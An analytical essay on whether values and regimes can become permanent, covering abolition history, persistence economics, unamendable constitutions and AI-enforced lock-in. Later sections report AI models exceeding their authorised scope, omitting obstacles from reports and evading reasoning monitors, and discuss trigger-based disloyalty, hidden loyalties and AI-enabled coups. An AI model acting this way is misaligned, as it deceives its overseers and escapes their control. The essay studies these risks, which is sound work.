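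Brown argued in *Moral Capital* (2006) that British abolition depended on the American War of Independence. Each side had accused the other of hypocrisy about freedom, and defeat left many Britons wondering what their empire was for. Opposing slavery became a way to look virtuous, and Evangelicals and Quakers found that it helped their own causes. MacAskill suggests that if Britain had kept its American colonies, it would have had a larger plantation lobby and been more reluctant to provoke a quarrel.

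Wyman-McCarthy thinks almost all current scholarship at least implies that mass opposition to slavery was not inevitable, so MacAskill is in the mainstream on this point. Historians object more to his emphasis on a few campaigners. Brown stresses that the moment was unusual, and the same activists might have failed twenty years earlier. More recent research describes several overlapping movements, Black and white, that used different arguments. Without the campaigners' London committee, there would still have been opposition from the slaves of Saint-Domingue, now Haiti, who began their own revolution in 1791 and had won their freedom before Parliament abolished even the slave trade.

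Another historian, David Eltis, thinks abolition became likely once people in north-western Europe accepted that everyone had equal rights, because slavery plainly contradicted that belief. Brown rejects the related idea that societies turn against slavery as they grow richer and better educated. He points out that the wealthiest European nations of the eighteenth century were deeply committed to slavery, and he knows of no slaveholding society in the Americas that gave it up because it had become unprofitable. But he admits that nobody can prove what would have happened otherwise, and he thinks the connection with the Industrial Revolution needs another generation of research.

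There is good evidence that slavery could have lasted well into the twentieth century, roughly as Brown claims, but much weaker evidence that it could have lasted indefinitely. Even a 1 per cent chance each year of a successful campaign after 1800 would have made abolition almost certain within 500 years. But slavery had already lasted several thousand years without a movement to end it everywhere, so the yearly chance must once have been far lower, and an order that only an unusual accident can end may last a very long time.

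### Do old customs still influence attitudes?

Since about 2000, economists have used statistics to look for values that persist. In a typical study, they compare places where something happened centuries ago with places where it did not, to see whether people there still differ.

The economist Ester Boserup suggested in 1970 that societies with ploughs came to see the fields as men's work and the home as women's place, because ploughing takes more upper-body strength than hoeing and is harder to combine with looking after children. Alberto Alesina, Paola Giuliano and Nathan Nunn tested this in *On the Origins of Gender Roles* (2013), using language to match ethnographic records of more than 1,200 ethnic groups to modern populations. After allowing for other differences, the share of women in the labour force in 2000 was about 15 percentage points lower in countries where everybody's ancestors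 had used the plough than in countries where nobody's had.

Societies that already kept women at home may have been quicker to adopt the plough. To account for this, Alesina and his co-authors compared societies by how well their climate and soil suited crops such as wheat and barley, which benefit more from ploughing than root crops and most millets do, and found the same pattern. Among the children of immigrants to the United States, they found that daughters of families from plough-using cultures were less likely to work than other women who had grown up in the country.

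Voigtländer and Voth's research on Nazi schooling covers a single lifetime, but their *Persecution Perpetuated* (2012) examines whether anti-Semitism persisted in German towns for six centuries. During the Black Death of 1348 to 1350, people in many German towns accused the Jews of poisoning wells and murdered them. The paper compares these towns with others that had Jewish communities at the time but no massacre. About 8 per cent of the towns with a massacre saw attacks on Jews in the 1920s, against about 1 per cent of the rest, although the second figure rests on very few attacks. The towns with massacres also gave the Nazis more votes in 1928 and sent more letters to the anti-Semitic newspaper *Der Stürmer*. Most German towns had expelled their Jews by the sixteenth century, so parents must have passed the prejudice on for generations with hardly any Jews nearby. The pattern was weaker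 in Hanseatic trading cities, where merchants dealt with outsiders all the time.

In *The Standard Errors of Persistence* (2019), the economist Morgan Kelly argued that many such findings may be accidents of geography. Neighbouring places tend to resemble each other in climate, religion, wealth and much else. Suppose a country has 200 districts, and the northern half once used ploughs and now has conservative views. A standard statistical test treats the districts as 200 separate pieces of evidence, but there may be only two, north and south, in which case the two traits had an even chance of falling in the same half by coincidence.

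Kelly generated random patterns in which nearby places had similar values, and substituted them for the real historical variable in 27 published studies. The random patterns often explained the modern outcome better than the historical variable did. In a follow-up, *Understanding Persistence* (2020), he added simple checks for broad geographical trends to 25 studies. The estimated effects typically fell by more than half, and most of the well-known results were no longer statistically significant.

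One reply is that customs travel with settlers and traders, so a check that removes every broad geographical trend may remove part of a genuine effect. Another is to choose comparisons that depend less on geography. Voigtländer and Voth also matched each town with others nearby and still found a difference. The immigrant daughters in the plough study all lived in the United States, so their surroundings can't explain the gap between them, though their parents' home countries are still geographically clustered. The econometricians Ulrich Müller and Mark Watson have since developed tests that allow for strong resemblance between neighbours, and their work confirms the danger Kelly described.

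The pogrom study seems the more reliable of the two, because it compares towns within one country. But the true effects in this literature are probably smaller than the published ones, and even the published effects fall far short of lock-in. More than nine in ten of the towns with a medieval massacre had no attack in the 1920s. A difference between two groups can also persist for centuries while both change enormously. In the United States, where most people's ancestors used ploughs, the share of women in the labour force rose from about a third in 1950 to about 60 per cent in 2000.

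### Clauses that nobody may amend

Lawmakers who distrust their successors can try to bind them directly. Hitler's Enabling Act passed with the two-thirds majority that the Weimar constitution required for an amendment, after his government had arrested or driven out the communist deputies. In response, Article 79(3) of West Germany's 1949 constitution, the Basic Law, forbids any amendment, however large its majority, that affects the principles of human dignity, democracy and the rule of law, or the division of the country into states that take part in making its laws. The Constitutional Court can strike down an amendment that breaks this rule, though it has never done so.

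*Unconstitutional Constitutional Amendments* (2017), by the Israeli legal scholar Yaniv Roznai, surveys constitutional clauses that prohibit certain amendments. Fewer than one in five constitutions adopted before 1945 had such a clause, compared with more than half of those adopted since 1989. Some clauses protect a republic, others a monarchy, a state religion or a secular state. Many can themselves be amended, so a parliament could in theory repeal the clause and then change what it protected. Roznai thinks courts should treat this as an illegitimate way around the clause.

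He does not think these clauses can bind a people forever. In his theory, a parliament that amends the constitution is using a power that the people lent it, so it may not destroy the constitution they made. But the people themselves can always make a new one. Under Article 146, the Basic Law will lapse when the German people freely adopt another constitution.

An unamendable clause also needs somebody to enforce it. The Honduran constitution of 1982 barred presidents from a second term and prohibited any amendment to that rule. In 2015 the country's Supreme Court set the ban aside, and the sitting president won another term in 2017.

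In March 1861, hoping to prevent civil war, Congress approved a constitutional amendment that would have barred any later amendment giving Congress power to interfere with slavery in the states. Only a few states ratified it before the war made it moot. In 1865 the states ratified the Thirteenth Amendment, which abolished slavery except as a punishment for crime. Even if the 1861 amendment had been ratified, the victorious North probably would not have felt bound by it.

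Most constitutions do not last long. In *The Endurance of National Constitutions* (2009), Zachary Elkins, Tom Ginsburg and James Melton studied every national constitution since 1789 and estimated their life expectancy at about 19 years. Only about one in five reaches the age of fifty. Coincidentally, Thomas Jefferson proposed in 1789 that every constitution expire after 19 years, so that the dead would not govern the living.

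Elkins and his co-authors also found that constitutions tend to last longer if they are fairly easy to amend. When people can't change a rule they have come to hate, they may discard the whole constitution. A founder's best way to keep a constitution in force is therefore to let later generations amend it, even though they may remove what he cared about.

### How a text changes without an amendment

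A law's meaning can change even when nobody alters its words. The Fourteenth Amendment to the American constitution, ratified in 1868, guarantees everyone "the equal protection of the laws". In *Plessy v. Ferguson* (1896), the Supreme Court held that Louisiana could require separate railway carriages for Black and white passengers. In *Brown v. Board of Education* (1954), it held that the same clause, its wording unchanged, forbade separate schools.

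General words like "equal" leave a lot for later readers to decide, and those readers bring the beliefs of their own time. The US Supreme Court judges who upheld racial segregation in 1896 and those who ruled against it in public schools in 1954 could both honestly say that they were following the text. Founders can try to prevent this by writing down exactly what they mean, but detailed rules go out of date sooner. India has one of the longest constitutions in the world and has amended it more than a hundred times since 1950.

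The people who write a law would have to be around to answer questions about it to preserve their values along with their words. In his essay for Forethought, MacAskill suggests that an AI-enforced constitution might come close to this, as if a court could still consult Madison and Hamilton whenever it was unsure.

### Could beliefs harden without anyone planning it?

Emperor Wu and the drafters of the Basic Law wanted their principles to last, but values might also become fixed without anyone intending it. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) suggests that large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, could have this effect. Developers train the models partly on what people write and prefer. The models repeat those opinions to millions of users, who become more confident of them, and developers then train the next model on what those users write.

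In the mathematical version, a group of people and one AI try to estimate an unknown number. Each person keeps taking imperfect measurements of it. The AI combines everyone's current beliefs and reports the result, which each person then mixes with their own measurements. People treat the AI's answer as independent evidence, although it already includes their own opinion, so they count that opinion twice.

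This matters more when people and the AI trust each other more. Suppose there are 100 people, and each person and the AI give each other's confidence a weight of 0.2. One unit of confidence from one person then adds 0.2 units to the AI's confidence, which in turn adds 0.04 units (0.2 × 0.2) to the confidence of each of the 100 people, or four units in all. The next round multiplies that total by four again. With weights of 0.05, the total after the first round would be only a quarter of a unit, and it would keep shrinking.

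Qiu and colleagues prove that the outcome depends on the number of people multiplied by the two weights. If the product is greater than one, early errors grow faster than new measurements can correct them, and the group has no chance of settling on the true answer. If it is one or less, the group is certain to settle on the true answer eventually. With 100 people, weights just above 0.1 are enough to make the group fail, although Qiu and colleagues note that people tend to give each opinion less weight as a group gets larger.

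The proof holds only if nobody ever notices the double counting. In the model, people also never talk to each other, and the AI learns only from them. Real users argue with friends and check facts, and newer AI systems learn some things without copying humans. The model also deals with a question that has a correct answer. It can explain how people become too sure of a factual mistake, but many moral and political disputes have no agreed measurement that could correct anyone.

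Qiu and colleagues then simulated the process in ordinary language. They had a small OpenAI model play both 100 people, with opinions taken from a Reddit debating forum, and the authority those people consulted. The four topics included whether population decline is good for future generations. Opinions started out divided but converged over the rounds of consultation, ending near one extreme on every topic. This is weak evidence about human beings because the same model played every part, was told how far to trust the authority, and received no new evidence.

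The real-world data came from WildChat, a collection of about 838,000 conversations between some 167,000 users and versions of ChatGPT over roughly a year. Qiu and colleagues extracted the concepts users mentioned that related to morality, politics or religion. They measured how varied these concepts were, and whether the trend turned downwards when the site switched to a newer version of the model. By their main measure, it did at all three switches they could examine.

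Other results were mixed. Over the whole period, users of GPT-4 raised a narrower range of these concepts, while users of the older GPT-3.5 raised a wider range. Among the most active 1 per cent of users, all six measures of diversity showed a decline after new versions arrived, but only two of the declines were statistically significant. Qiu and colleagues call the evidence preliminary and say they aren't certain what caused the drops. Their data also record what people asked a chatbot about rather than what they believe, and someone may start using it mainly for tax returns without changing their opinions about religion.

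Kazeev and Phan (2026) describe a related danger in *Position*: a model that repeats a user's misconception helps to harden it. They rely on earlier psychological research, which found that repetition can make false claims feel truer, and report no new experiment. They propose training AI systems to be accurate and honest even where users would prefer agreement. In Qiu and colleagues' model, this would reduce the weight the AI gives to its users' opinions and so weaken the loop, at least on factual questions.

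A proper test would have to change what the chatbot tells some randomly chosen users and follow their beliefs over time. Qiu and colleagues propose doing this with a browser extension that alters the chatbot's answers, and they think chatbot companies could do it on a much larger scale. No published study seems to have tested the whole loop this way.

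## Could advanced AI remove the causes of political change?

Every ruler and lawgiver in recorded history has depended on soldiers, heirs or judges. Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* argues that AGI would let a government do without all of them. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman claim that people could then store a detailed record of almost any set of values without losing information. People could also build institutions out of AI systems that would competently pursue those values until something external stopped them, or until the values themselves required them to stop. If most of the world's economic and military powers agreed to set up such an institution and armed it, it could last for at least millions of years.

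MacAskill gives the argument a concrete form. Suppose one country, company or coalition dominates the world militarily and wants to enforce a long and complicated constitution forever. It could proceed like this:

1. Train an AGI to understand the constitution, with enforcing it as its goal.
2. Give that AGI power. It might run the country itself. Or the government might build all its military and police robots to obey the constitution, to stop anyone from making disloyal robots, and to consult the AGI in unclear cases.
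3. Keep copies of the AGI in several places, so that no single accident or attack can destroy it.
4. Reload the original from time to time, to check that the working systems have kept their goals while learning.

The full argument matches each cause of past instability with a remedy:

| What ended or changed earlier orders | Example | What an AGI-run state might do |
|---|---|---|
| Later judges read the founders' words differently | Segregated American schools, lawful under an unchanged text until 1954 | Consult stored minds that know what the founders wanted |
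| Enemies destroy the believers | The Cathars | Keep copies all over the world |
| Soldiers and officials refuse orders | Moscow in August 1991 | Give their jobs to AI systems |
| Successors have other aims | Khrushchev after Stalin, Deng after Mao | Use systems that do not die, and reset them often |
| Foreign armies invade, or freer countries set an example | Germany in 1945, the Soviet Union in the 1980s | Allow no rival power to exist |
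| Inventions help new values to spread | Printing and the Reformation | Stop inventing, or last until nothing major is left to invent |

### Storing a goal

Nobody can ask a written text what it means, so Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman propose storing goals as minds. One option is a whole-brain emulation, a computer simulation of a particular person's brain detailed enough to think as that person does. They expect AGI to come sooner than emulation, so they focus on AI systems designed to give mostly unambiguous judgements about new situations. When a hard case comes up, an institution starts the stored mind afresh, describes the case to it and follows its verdict.

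A stored mind is a large computer file, and files decay as hardware fails. Digital error correction stores extra information that allows a machine to detect and repair the damage. The simplest version is to keep several copies, compare them regularly and overwrite any copy that disagrees with the majority. Suppose each copy has a 1 per cent chance of becoming corrupted between two checks, independently of the others. With three copies, the majority is wrong only if at least two fail together, which has a probability of 3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³, or about 3 in 10,000. With five copies, at least three must fail, and the probability drops to about 1 in 100,000. If the institution checks and repairs its copies once a year, the chances work out as follows:

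| Copies | Chance of a wrong majority at each check | Chance of a million years without one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | effectively none |
| 3 | 3 in 10,000 | effectively none |
| 5 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 19,000 |
| 7 | 1 in 3 million | 71 in 100 |
| 9 | 1 in 80 million | 99 in 100 |

Storage is the least doubtful part of the argument. Nine fairly unreliable disks, checked once a year, would be enough to preserve data for a million years, and real systems use more efficient error-correcting codes and check far more often.

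However, the calculation depends on the copies failing independently. If there is also a 1 in 10,000 chance each year that a single event corrupts every copy, the institution will on average lose its goal after about ten thousand years, however many copies it has. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman would guard against local accidents by spreading copies across the Earth and eventually other planets. They argue that events that damage many files at once are rare and usually easy to notice, so the institution can replace one site before another fails.

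They don't worry much about global natural disasters either. They cite Ord's estimate that natural risks have about a 1 in 10,000 chance per century of permanently ending civilisation. At that rate, even a civilisation of ordinary humans would have a 37 per cent chance of surviving a million years. They expect AI systems to do better, because asteroids and supervolcanoes threaten the whole world mainly by filling the sky with dust and killing plants, and machines can run on nuclear power. They are less sure about hackers, because an attack that spread through one worldwide system might do damage that a more divided world would escape.

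### Why a perfect copy is not enough

Error correction protects the data that specify a goal, but it can't settle what the goal means in a changed world. Suppose a constitution that gives every adult one vote is stored in nine places, and people later learn to make digital copies of themselves. The founders never considered whether each copy should get a vote. Comparing the nine stored texts doesn't answer that question, because they all have the same wording.

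A stored founder could answer, but only after learning what digital copies are and what would happen if they could vote. Somebody has to choose what to tell him and in what order, and that choice could change his answer. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest starting many copies of the founder, briefing each differently, and letting some of them advise on how to brief the rest before they all discuss the case. If the verdict still depends on the order in which the copies heard the arguments, the founder's values probably don't settle the question. The institution could then choose a second-best but not disastrous option and avoid the subject in future.

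This reply works well for a single case, since the institution only has to keep its answers within a narrow range, but a long series of cases is harder. After five thousand years, the founder would have to hear about thousands of earlier rulings. Each ruling might be reasonable given the ones before it, even though the end result would have horrified him at the start. The institution could test for this by describing its current arrangements to a copy of him that has learned nothing new and asking whether he objects. Finnveden and his co-authors propose a similar check. But the copy might object only because he doesn't yet understand the current world, as a medieval bishop would object to much of modern life. The institution would then have to decide which version of the founder to believe, and he may have left no instructions about that.

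### Staff who do not refuse orders

In an AGI-run state, machines would do the work of soldiers, clerks and power-station engineers. People could then no longer bring down the government by withdrawing their cooperation, because a general strike would stop nothing essential and there would be no human army to mutiny. They could hurt it only by attacking it. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman note that human staff nearly always have desires besides their employer's goal, such as survival, status and sex, while designers might build an AI system that pursues that goal more single-mindedly.

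All of this depends on alignment, which may fail. One reply is that a government seeking lock-in would face an easier alignment problem than AI companies do. It would need only human-level systems. If it were dominant, it could use slow and expensive alignment methods, because it could ban everyone else from running cheaper or faster unaligned systems. The machines' values would also only have to be close to the founders'. A founder might well accept one small error at the start if the alternative were a long line of human heirs, whose values could drift further.

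AI systems in 2026 did not reliably meet even this easier standard. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the September announcement of the model of that name, describes a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task will go beyond its authorised target. An earlier model, running without its usual safeguards, did so 48 per cent of the time, and GPT-6 Astra never did. Later that month OpenAI cancelled the release of the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. Rai's *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (2026) quotes the company's head of safety systems as saying it "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorised scope. Mediafax's *OpenAI abandonează GPT-6.1 Astra înainte de lansare*, relaying a Reuters report, adds that the model had improved in other ways, such as by avoiding tasks less often.

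Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that a further version, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out that November. OpenAI had paused training of its most capable systems and resumed only after cutting off their internet access. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes safety findings from OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026). The new model performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but it was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. It also showed more signs of recognising that it was being tested, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its written reasoning.

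A company built these products quickly and under commercial pressure, so their faults are weak evidence about what a patient world government could achieve in fifty years. OpenAI's tests also caught the problem with GPT-6.1 before release. But good behaviour in one version did not reliably carry over to the next, which suggests that a government would have to solve the alignment problem again each time it improved its AI.

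The signs that GPT-6.2 can recognise tests also raise a difficulty for Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, whose argument relies heavily on testing. They argue that testers at least as capable as the system they test would notice any clue that it was being tested, and could remove it. That may still be true of testers who are themselves AGIs, but finding and removing every clue looks harder in practice than their argument suggests.

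### Keeping the machines from changing

An AI system that starts out loyal might not stay loyal. People's goals change with hunger, age, social pressure and new arguments, and designers could presumably build a machine that most of these don't affect. But the machine would still have to learn, and learning may shift its goals.

As their main remedy, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman propose giving most control to systems that have changed little. An AI policeman could return to a tested state at the end of every shift. An AI scientist might need to remember years of work on one problem, so copies that had spent much less time on it would have to approve each new design. Karnofsky, in *Weak point in “most important century”*, imagines a whole society of digital people in a simulated environment that would reset itself if any key feature changed.

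The institution would also keep retesting its systems. Testers could put copies through simulated coups and disasters while reading their internal computations. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman illustrate how much this might reveal by imagining similar tests on a human. The testers hold thousands of conversations with copies of him, some relaxed, some stressful and some while he is on drugs, and monitor his brain for signs of lying.

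A disloyal system could still pass the tests if it behaved well until it saw a signal that the testers cannot produce, such as the factors of an enormous number, which are easy to check but practically impossible to find. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman would put systems under extra supervision whenever such an input appeared, and would look for disloyal intentions directly in the systems' computations. They think an institution willing to pay for it could more likely than not make its AI transparent enough for this, though they are significantly uncertain.

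Their remedy for random drift is to decide by majority vote. The arithmetic is the same as for stored files. If five AI judges each have an independent 1 per cent chance of having drifted, at least three of them will have drifted in about one case in 100,000. But five copies of one mind are not independent in the way five disks are. An argument that persuades one copy will probably persuade the others, and they will then vote unanimously for the wrong answer. If one case in a thousand contains such an argument, the judges will be wrong at least that often, a hundred times more than the calculation suggests, and adding more copies won't reduce the error rate. Judges built to different designs would share fewer weaknesses, but it would be harder to give them all exactly the same goal.

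Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman say the institution could deal with shared errors by finding out which inputs cause trouble and redesigning the systems that mishandle them. If that failed, it could train simple programs to recognise dangerous arguments and stop them from reaching any important system. In the extreme case, it would ban whole areas of philosophy.

They also think most systems should defer to a central interpreter of the institution's values, because separate interpreters might slowly come to disagree and conflict. But if the central interpreter changed its mind, the change would reach every soldier and clerk at once. Party discipline arguably helped Gorbachev dismantle the Soviet system, because officials used to obeying the general secretary kept obeying him as he did it. An institution could require several central interpreters to agree, but this wouldn't help if the same argument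 persuaded all of them.

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman acknowledge that constantly resetting and testing AI systems could be a moral catastrophe if the systems turn out to be conscious, and note that unscrupulous rulers might do it anyway.

### Would a world without rivals stagnate?

A dominant institution would still have to stop anyone else from becoming strong enough to challenge it. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman consider an extreme method: assigning a loyal AI system to watch each person all the time. They note that in 2022 it cost about $10 an hour to rent computing power roughly equal to a human brain's. At that price, watching eight billion people around the clock would have cost about $700 trillion a year, or about seven times the output of the world economy. They report that the price of computing has historically fallen 6-fold to 300-fold per decade. A hundredfold fall would reduce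 the cost to about 7 per cent of 2022 world output, and they expect a world with AGI to be much richer.

They doubt that so much surveillance would be necessary. The institution would mainly have to prevent people from building weapons of mass destruction or a rival army, and from leaving to start an independent civilisation in space. It would have little reason to censor political opinions, since its essential staff would be machines that those opinions could not win over. A protest also could not snowball as it does in Kuran's model if a loyal machine police force were large enough to deal with everybody. A permanent regime might therefore allow more free speech than most dictatorships do.

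A government that banned troublesome philosophy, new AI designs or scientific research would probably stagnate. Stagnation may eventually doom an isolated dictatorship, as Caplan argued, but a world government has no neighbours to fall behind. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman are especially confident that an order could last for millions of years on Earth because it could do so even under complete stagnation. If nothing new ever happened, the institution would face few cases that its founders hadn't considered, and its machines would need to learn very little.

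A regime could endanger itself by stopping research too early. Complex life on Earth will die out in one to two billion years as the Sun changes, and the regime might not survive that if it had never learned to leave the planet. It would also be badly prepared to meet an alien civilisation, although Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman cite models that put such a meeting billions of years away. Both dangers are much too distant to help the people living under the regime.

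The reply about stagnation fails if rivals remain, and Karnofsky thinks competition between societies is the cause of change that technology is least likely to remove. Governments of digital people could still attack one another. But he says this competition might end if a lead of a few months in AI became the equivalent of several centuries of progress, if the major powers agreed to divide up the galaxy, or if settlements in space proved easy to defend.

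If competition continued, the distant future might still be predictable. Karnofsky suggests that the hardest-working and most aggressive beings could end up populating most of the galaxy, regardless of what anyone wanted. No regime's values would then be permanent, except perhaps those of a regime that happened to value hard work and aggression.

### Feasible is not the same as likely

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue mainly that long-term stability is feasible. They consider their arguments about storage and dominance solid, but are somewhat less certain about alignment and drift. They know of no credible objection to total stability, but have no argument that rules out every source of drift. Leaving aliens aside, they think it more likely than not that a society could remain stable for a trillion years, and they consider at least a 20 per cent chance fairly robustly supported. Karnofsky,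 who reaches similar conclusions with a shorter argument, calls his earlier treatment "pretty hand-wavy" and says he is far from confident.

The doubt about drift is probably the most serious, because an institution would find it hard to prove in advance that it had solved the problem. If it ran a million copies of its AI system for a year and none drifted, it could be fairly confident that such failures occur less than about three times in a million copy-years. But for even odds of lasting a million years, the yearly risk would have to be about a quarter of that. The test would also cover only faults that appear at random, not those that take a thousand years to develop. Frequent resets prevent slow changes inside any one machine, but the institution would still accumulate rulings, records and procedures, and nobody could test the effect of a hundred thousand years of those.

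### Immortal rulers, finished technology and safe borders

MacAskill compares history to a roulette wheel, which is unpredictable while it spins but always stops with the ball in one slot. He thinks several further developments could help history settle into one lasting state.

One of these is immortality, either through a cure for ageing or in digital form. MacAskill imagines Stalin in the 1950s uploading his mind, or training an AGI to imitate him very closely, and then filling the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. MacAskill thinks such a regime could last indefinitely if nobody outside interfered.

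This seems doubtful. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman point out in another context that human goals are partly selfish, so copies of one person could come into conflict as each pursued its own happiness. Copies of Stalin, for example, would share his willingness to have colleagues shot. A ruler would be better served by AI systems designed to keep him in power than by copies of himself.

An immortal ruler might also change his mind, since he would have more time to do so than past dictators had. MacAskill suggests that people may eventually be able to edit their own beliefs and desires. A religious zealot could make himself permanently certain of his faith, and a party loyalist could make his loyalty irrevocable. Someone who wanted to obey a certain teacher, and wanted to keep that desire, would have a reason not to edit it away. A ruler who permanently fixed a belief or desire could not change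 his mind about it, but he also could not correct a mistake, even if it endangered his rule.

Inventions can upset an established political order. Farming favoured societies that accepted hierarchy, and printing helped Protestantism to spread. This could no longer happen after technological maturity, the point at which people have invented every major technology. MacAskill adds that change should slow down well before then, as fewer discoveries remain, and that advanced AI would help leaders to foresee dangers and avoid blunders. But a regime would first have to survive until maturity. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman expect AGI to speed up technological and social change so much that a single year could bring a great deal of turmoil. AI might eventually make a political order permanent, but the transition could be the least stable period in history.

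Defence-dominance means that holding territory takes much less effort and fewer resources than conquering it. If it lasted, several powers could each keep their territory without a world government. Castles and trenches gave defenders this advantage until attackers found ways to overcome them. MacAskill thinks distance might make the advantage permanent in space. He estimates that sending small spacecraft at close to the speed of light to every star system in the Milky Way, and to every reachable galaxy beyond it, would take only minutes or hours of the Sun's total energy output. If star systems are very hard to attack, whoever claims them first could keep them indefinitely.

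Secure borders would make the division of territory permanent, but not necessarily the values of the people inside each territory, who could still have revolutions and reforms. Defence-dominance would remove the danger of conquest from outside, which ended the Reich, but not the kind of internal change that ended the Soviet Union.

### Does "lock-in escape velocity" work?

A government wouldn't need all of this technology at the start. Under MacAskill's idea of "lock-in escape velocity", it would first secure its rule for ten years, then use that time to secure another twenty, then another forty, and so on. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman point out that this gradual approach would also spread out the cost, and that the rulers wouldn't have to decide at once exactly what to make permanent.

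Whether this works depends on how the risk changes from one step to the next. The table compares a government that has a 10 per cent chance of failing at every step with one whose chance of failing starts at 10 per cent and halves at each step.

| Steps completed | Years since the start | Still in power if the risk stays at 10% per step | Still in power if the risk halves at each step |
|---|---|---|---|
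| 1 | 10 | 90% | 90% |
| 5 | 310 | 59% | 82% |
| 10 | 10,230 | 35% | 81% |
| 20 | 10.5 million | 12% | 81% |
| No limit | forever | 0% | 81% |

With a constant risk per step, the government is certain to fall eventually. But if that risk is 10 per cent, it still has a 12 per cent chance of lasting more than ten million years, far better than any past state could have expected. This is because each step is twice as long as the last, so the risk per year roughly halves each time. If the risk per step halves as well, nearly all the danger comes in the first few decades. Even a government with a 30 per cent chance of failing at the first step would then have about an even chance of lasting forever.

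The risk per step might fall because the government learns from its mistakes, builds better machines and has fewer enemies left. But some risks may not shrink however much it spends, and a government that has survived for centuries could still fall to one that was there from the start. Suppose there is a constant 1 in 10,000 chance each year that a hidden flaw shared by all its AI systems brings it down. Over the first ten years, this adds only a tenth of a percentage point to the chance of collapse, and the rulers would probably never notice it. Over the eleventh step, which lasts 10,240 years, the flaw alone would have a 64 per cent chance of bringing the government down.

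MacAskill thinks the American founders' liberal values may already be on a path like this. He suggests that if the United States develops superintelligent AI first and builds institutions that use AI to enforce those values, the founders will have influenced the very distant future much as they wished. But later generations have been free to amend and reinterpret the founders' constitution, and a strictly enforced version might not have survived the dispute over slavery.

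## Could one group gain enough power to make its rule permanent?

A government that already dominated the world might be able to use AI to stay in power for a very long time. But someone would first have to gain that much power, and in the past other people have been able to prevent that. David Hume explained this in 1741 by arguing that force is always on the side of the governed, so every government depends on opinion. Even a Roman emperor who could drive his ordinary subjects like animals, he wrote, had to lead his own guards "like men, by their opinion".

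The more people a plotter needs, the more likely it is that one of them will refuse or inform on the others. Suppose each accomplice in a coup has a 5 per cent chance of doing so. A plot that needs 10 people then has about a 60 per cent chance of getting everyone's cooperation, while one that needs 100 has a chance of about 1 in 170. Real accomplices don't decide independently, since soldiers are more likely to obey if they expect everyone else to. But a plotter would need fewer willing people if machines could do most of the accomplices' work, a possibility that *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) raises.

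### Could a few people take over a country?

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a Forethought report, that AI more capable than humans could let a handful of people, or just one, seize control of a country, even an established democracy. They describe three things that would make this easier.

Leaders could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems personally loyal to them. A president who orders the army to close the legislature needs thousands of people to obey, and some might refuse because they take their oath to the constitution seriously. An AI system has no such commitment unless its builders give it one. A president could also make the change slowly and legally, automating one agency at a time in the name of efficiency.

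Hidden loyalties in AI systems would help people who don't hold office gain power. Someone in charge of an AI project could build systems that appear to serve their customers but secretly serve him. If the army bought them, he would have systems loyal to him inside it without ever having joined. AI systems also help build later AI systems, so a hidden loyalty might spread from one generation to the next.

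A small group with exclusive access to the most capable AI systems would have much better advice and tools than anyone else. If one company or agency were far ahead of its rivals, the few people controlling its systems could use them for strategy, persuasion and weapons research without the public or most of the government knowing. The danger is greater if AI speeds up AI research, because a lead of a few months could then become very large.

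Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want AI developers to forbid their systems from helping with coups, and to enforce this rule on executives as well as customers. They recommend that outside experts check the systems for hidden loyalties and that several independent bodies have access to the most capable ones. They also want governments to supervise AI projects more closely, set rules for their own use of AI, and buy the systems they most depend on from more than one supplier. If an army had three suppliers, a disloyal system from one would at least face opposition from the other two suppliers' systems.

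There is some evidence that auditors can find hidden aims. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Anthropic researchers trained a model to pursue a concealed goal and asked four teams to find it. Three succeeded. The fourth failed, but it could only talk to the model and couldn't see its training data or internal workings. The result is encouraging, but the teams knew there was something to find, and the people who hid the goal weren't trying to escape detection.

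A rule that AI must obey the law would also offer limited protection. An army of law-abiding robots might have accepted Hitler's Enabling Act, since it passed with the required majority. A human officer could have seen that deputies had been arrested before the vote and judged the act illegitimate. In a constitutional crisis, both sides usually claim to be acting legally, so somebody has to decide whose orders count. Builders could give machines the discretion to make that decision, but the machines might then refuse orders for reasons nobody had foreseen.

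Even a successful coup would give the plotters only one country. The other countries would still have armies, and the new rulers could still quarrel or die. The coup would probably lead to permanent rule only if the country was already more powerful than the others and extending its lead.

### Could one country outgrow the rest?

MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI to produce about a century of technological progress in less than ten years. They estimate that the total thinking done by AI is growing more than 500 times faster than that done by humans, so once the two are about equal, research should speed up enormously. In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Davidson asks whether the leading country could use such a period to become dominant without attacking anyone.

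When countries all grow at the same steady percentage rate, their relative sizes never change. Davidson thinks AGI could alter this because a country could spend its output on building more machine workers, which would produce more output to spend on still more workers. Its growth rate would then rise as its economy got bigger. In the simple version, an economy that starts at size *Y₀* reaches *Y₀* / (1 − *kY₀t*) after time *t*, where *k* is a constant. The table shows what happens if a leading country starts with 60 per cent of world output, and it and the rest of the world both follow this formula without trading with or copying each other.

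| Leader's output | Everyone else's output | Leader's share |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 40 | 60% |
| 120 | 60 | 67% |
| 600 | 100 | 86% |
| 6,000 | 118 | 98% |
| 60,000 | 120 | 99.8% |

In the fourth row, everyone else is nearly three times richer than before, and the leader is a hundred times richer. The leader therefore needs an enormous boom to dominate this way. The formula also makes output infinite at a certain date, so it must stop holding before that date. The leader's final share depends on how much output grows before it does.

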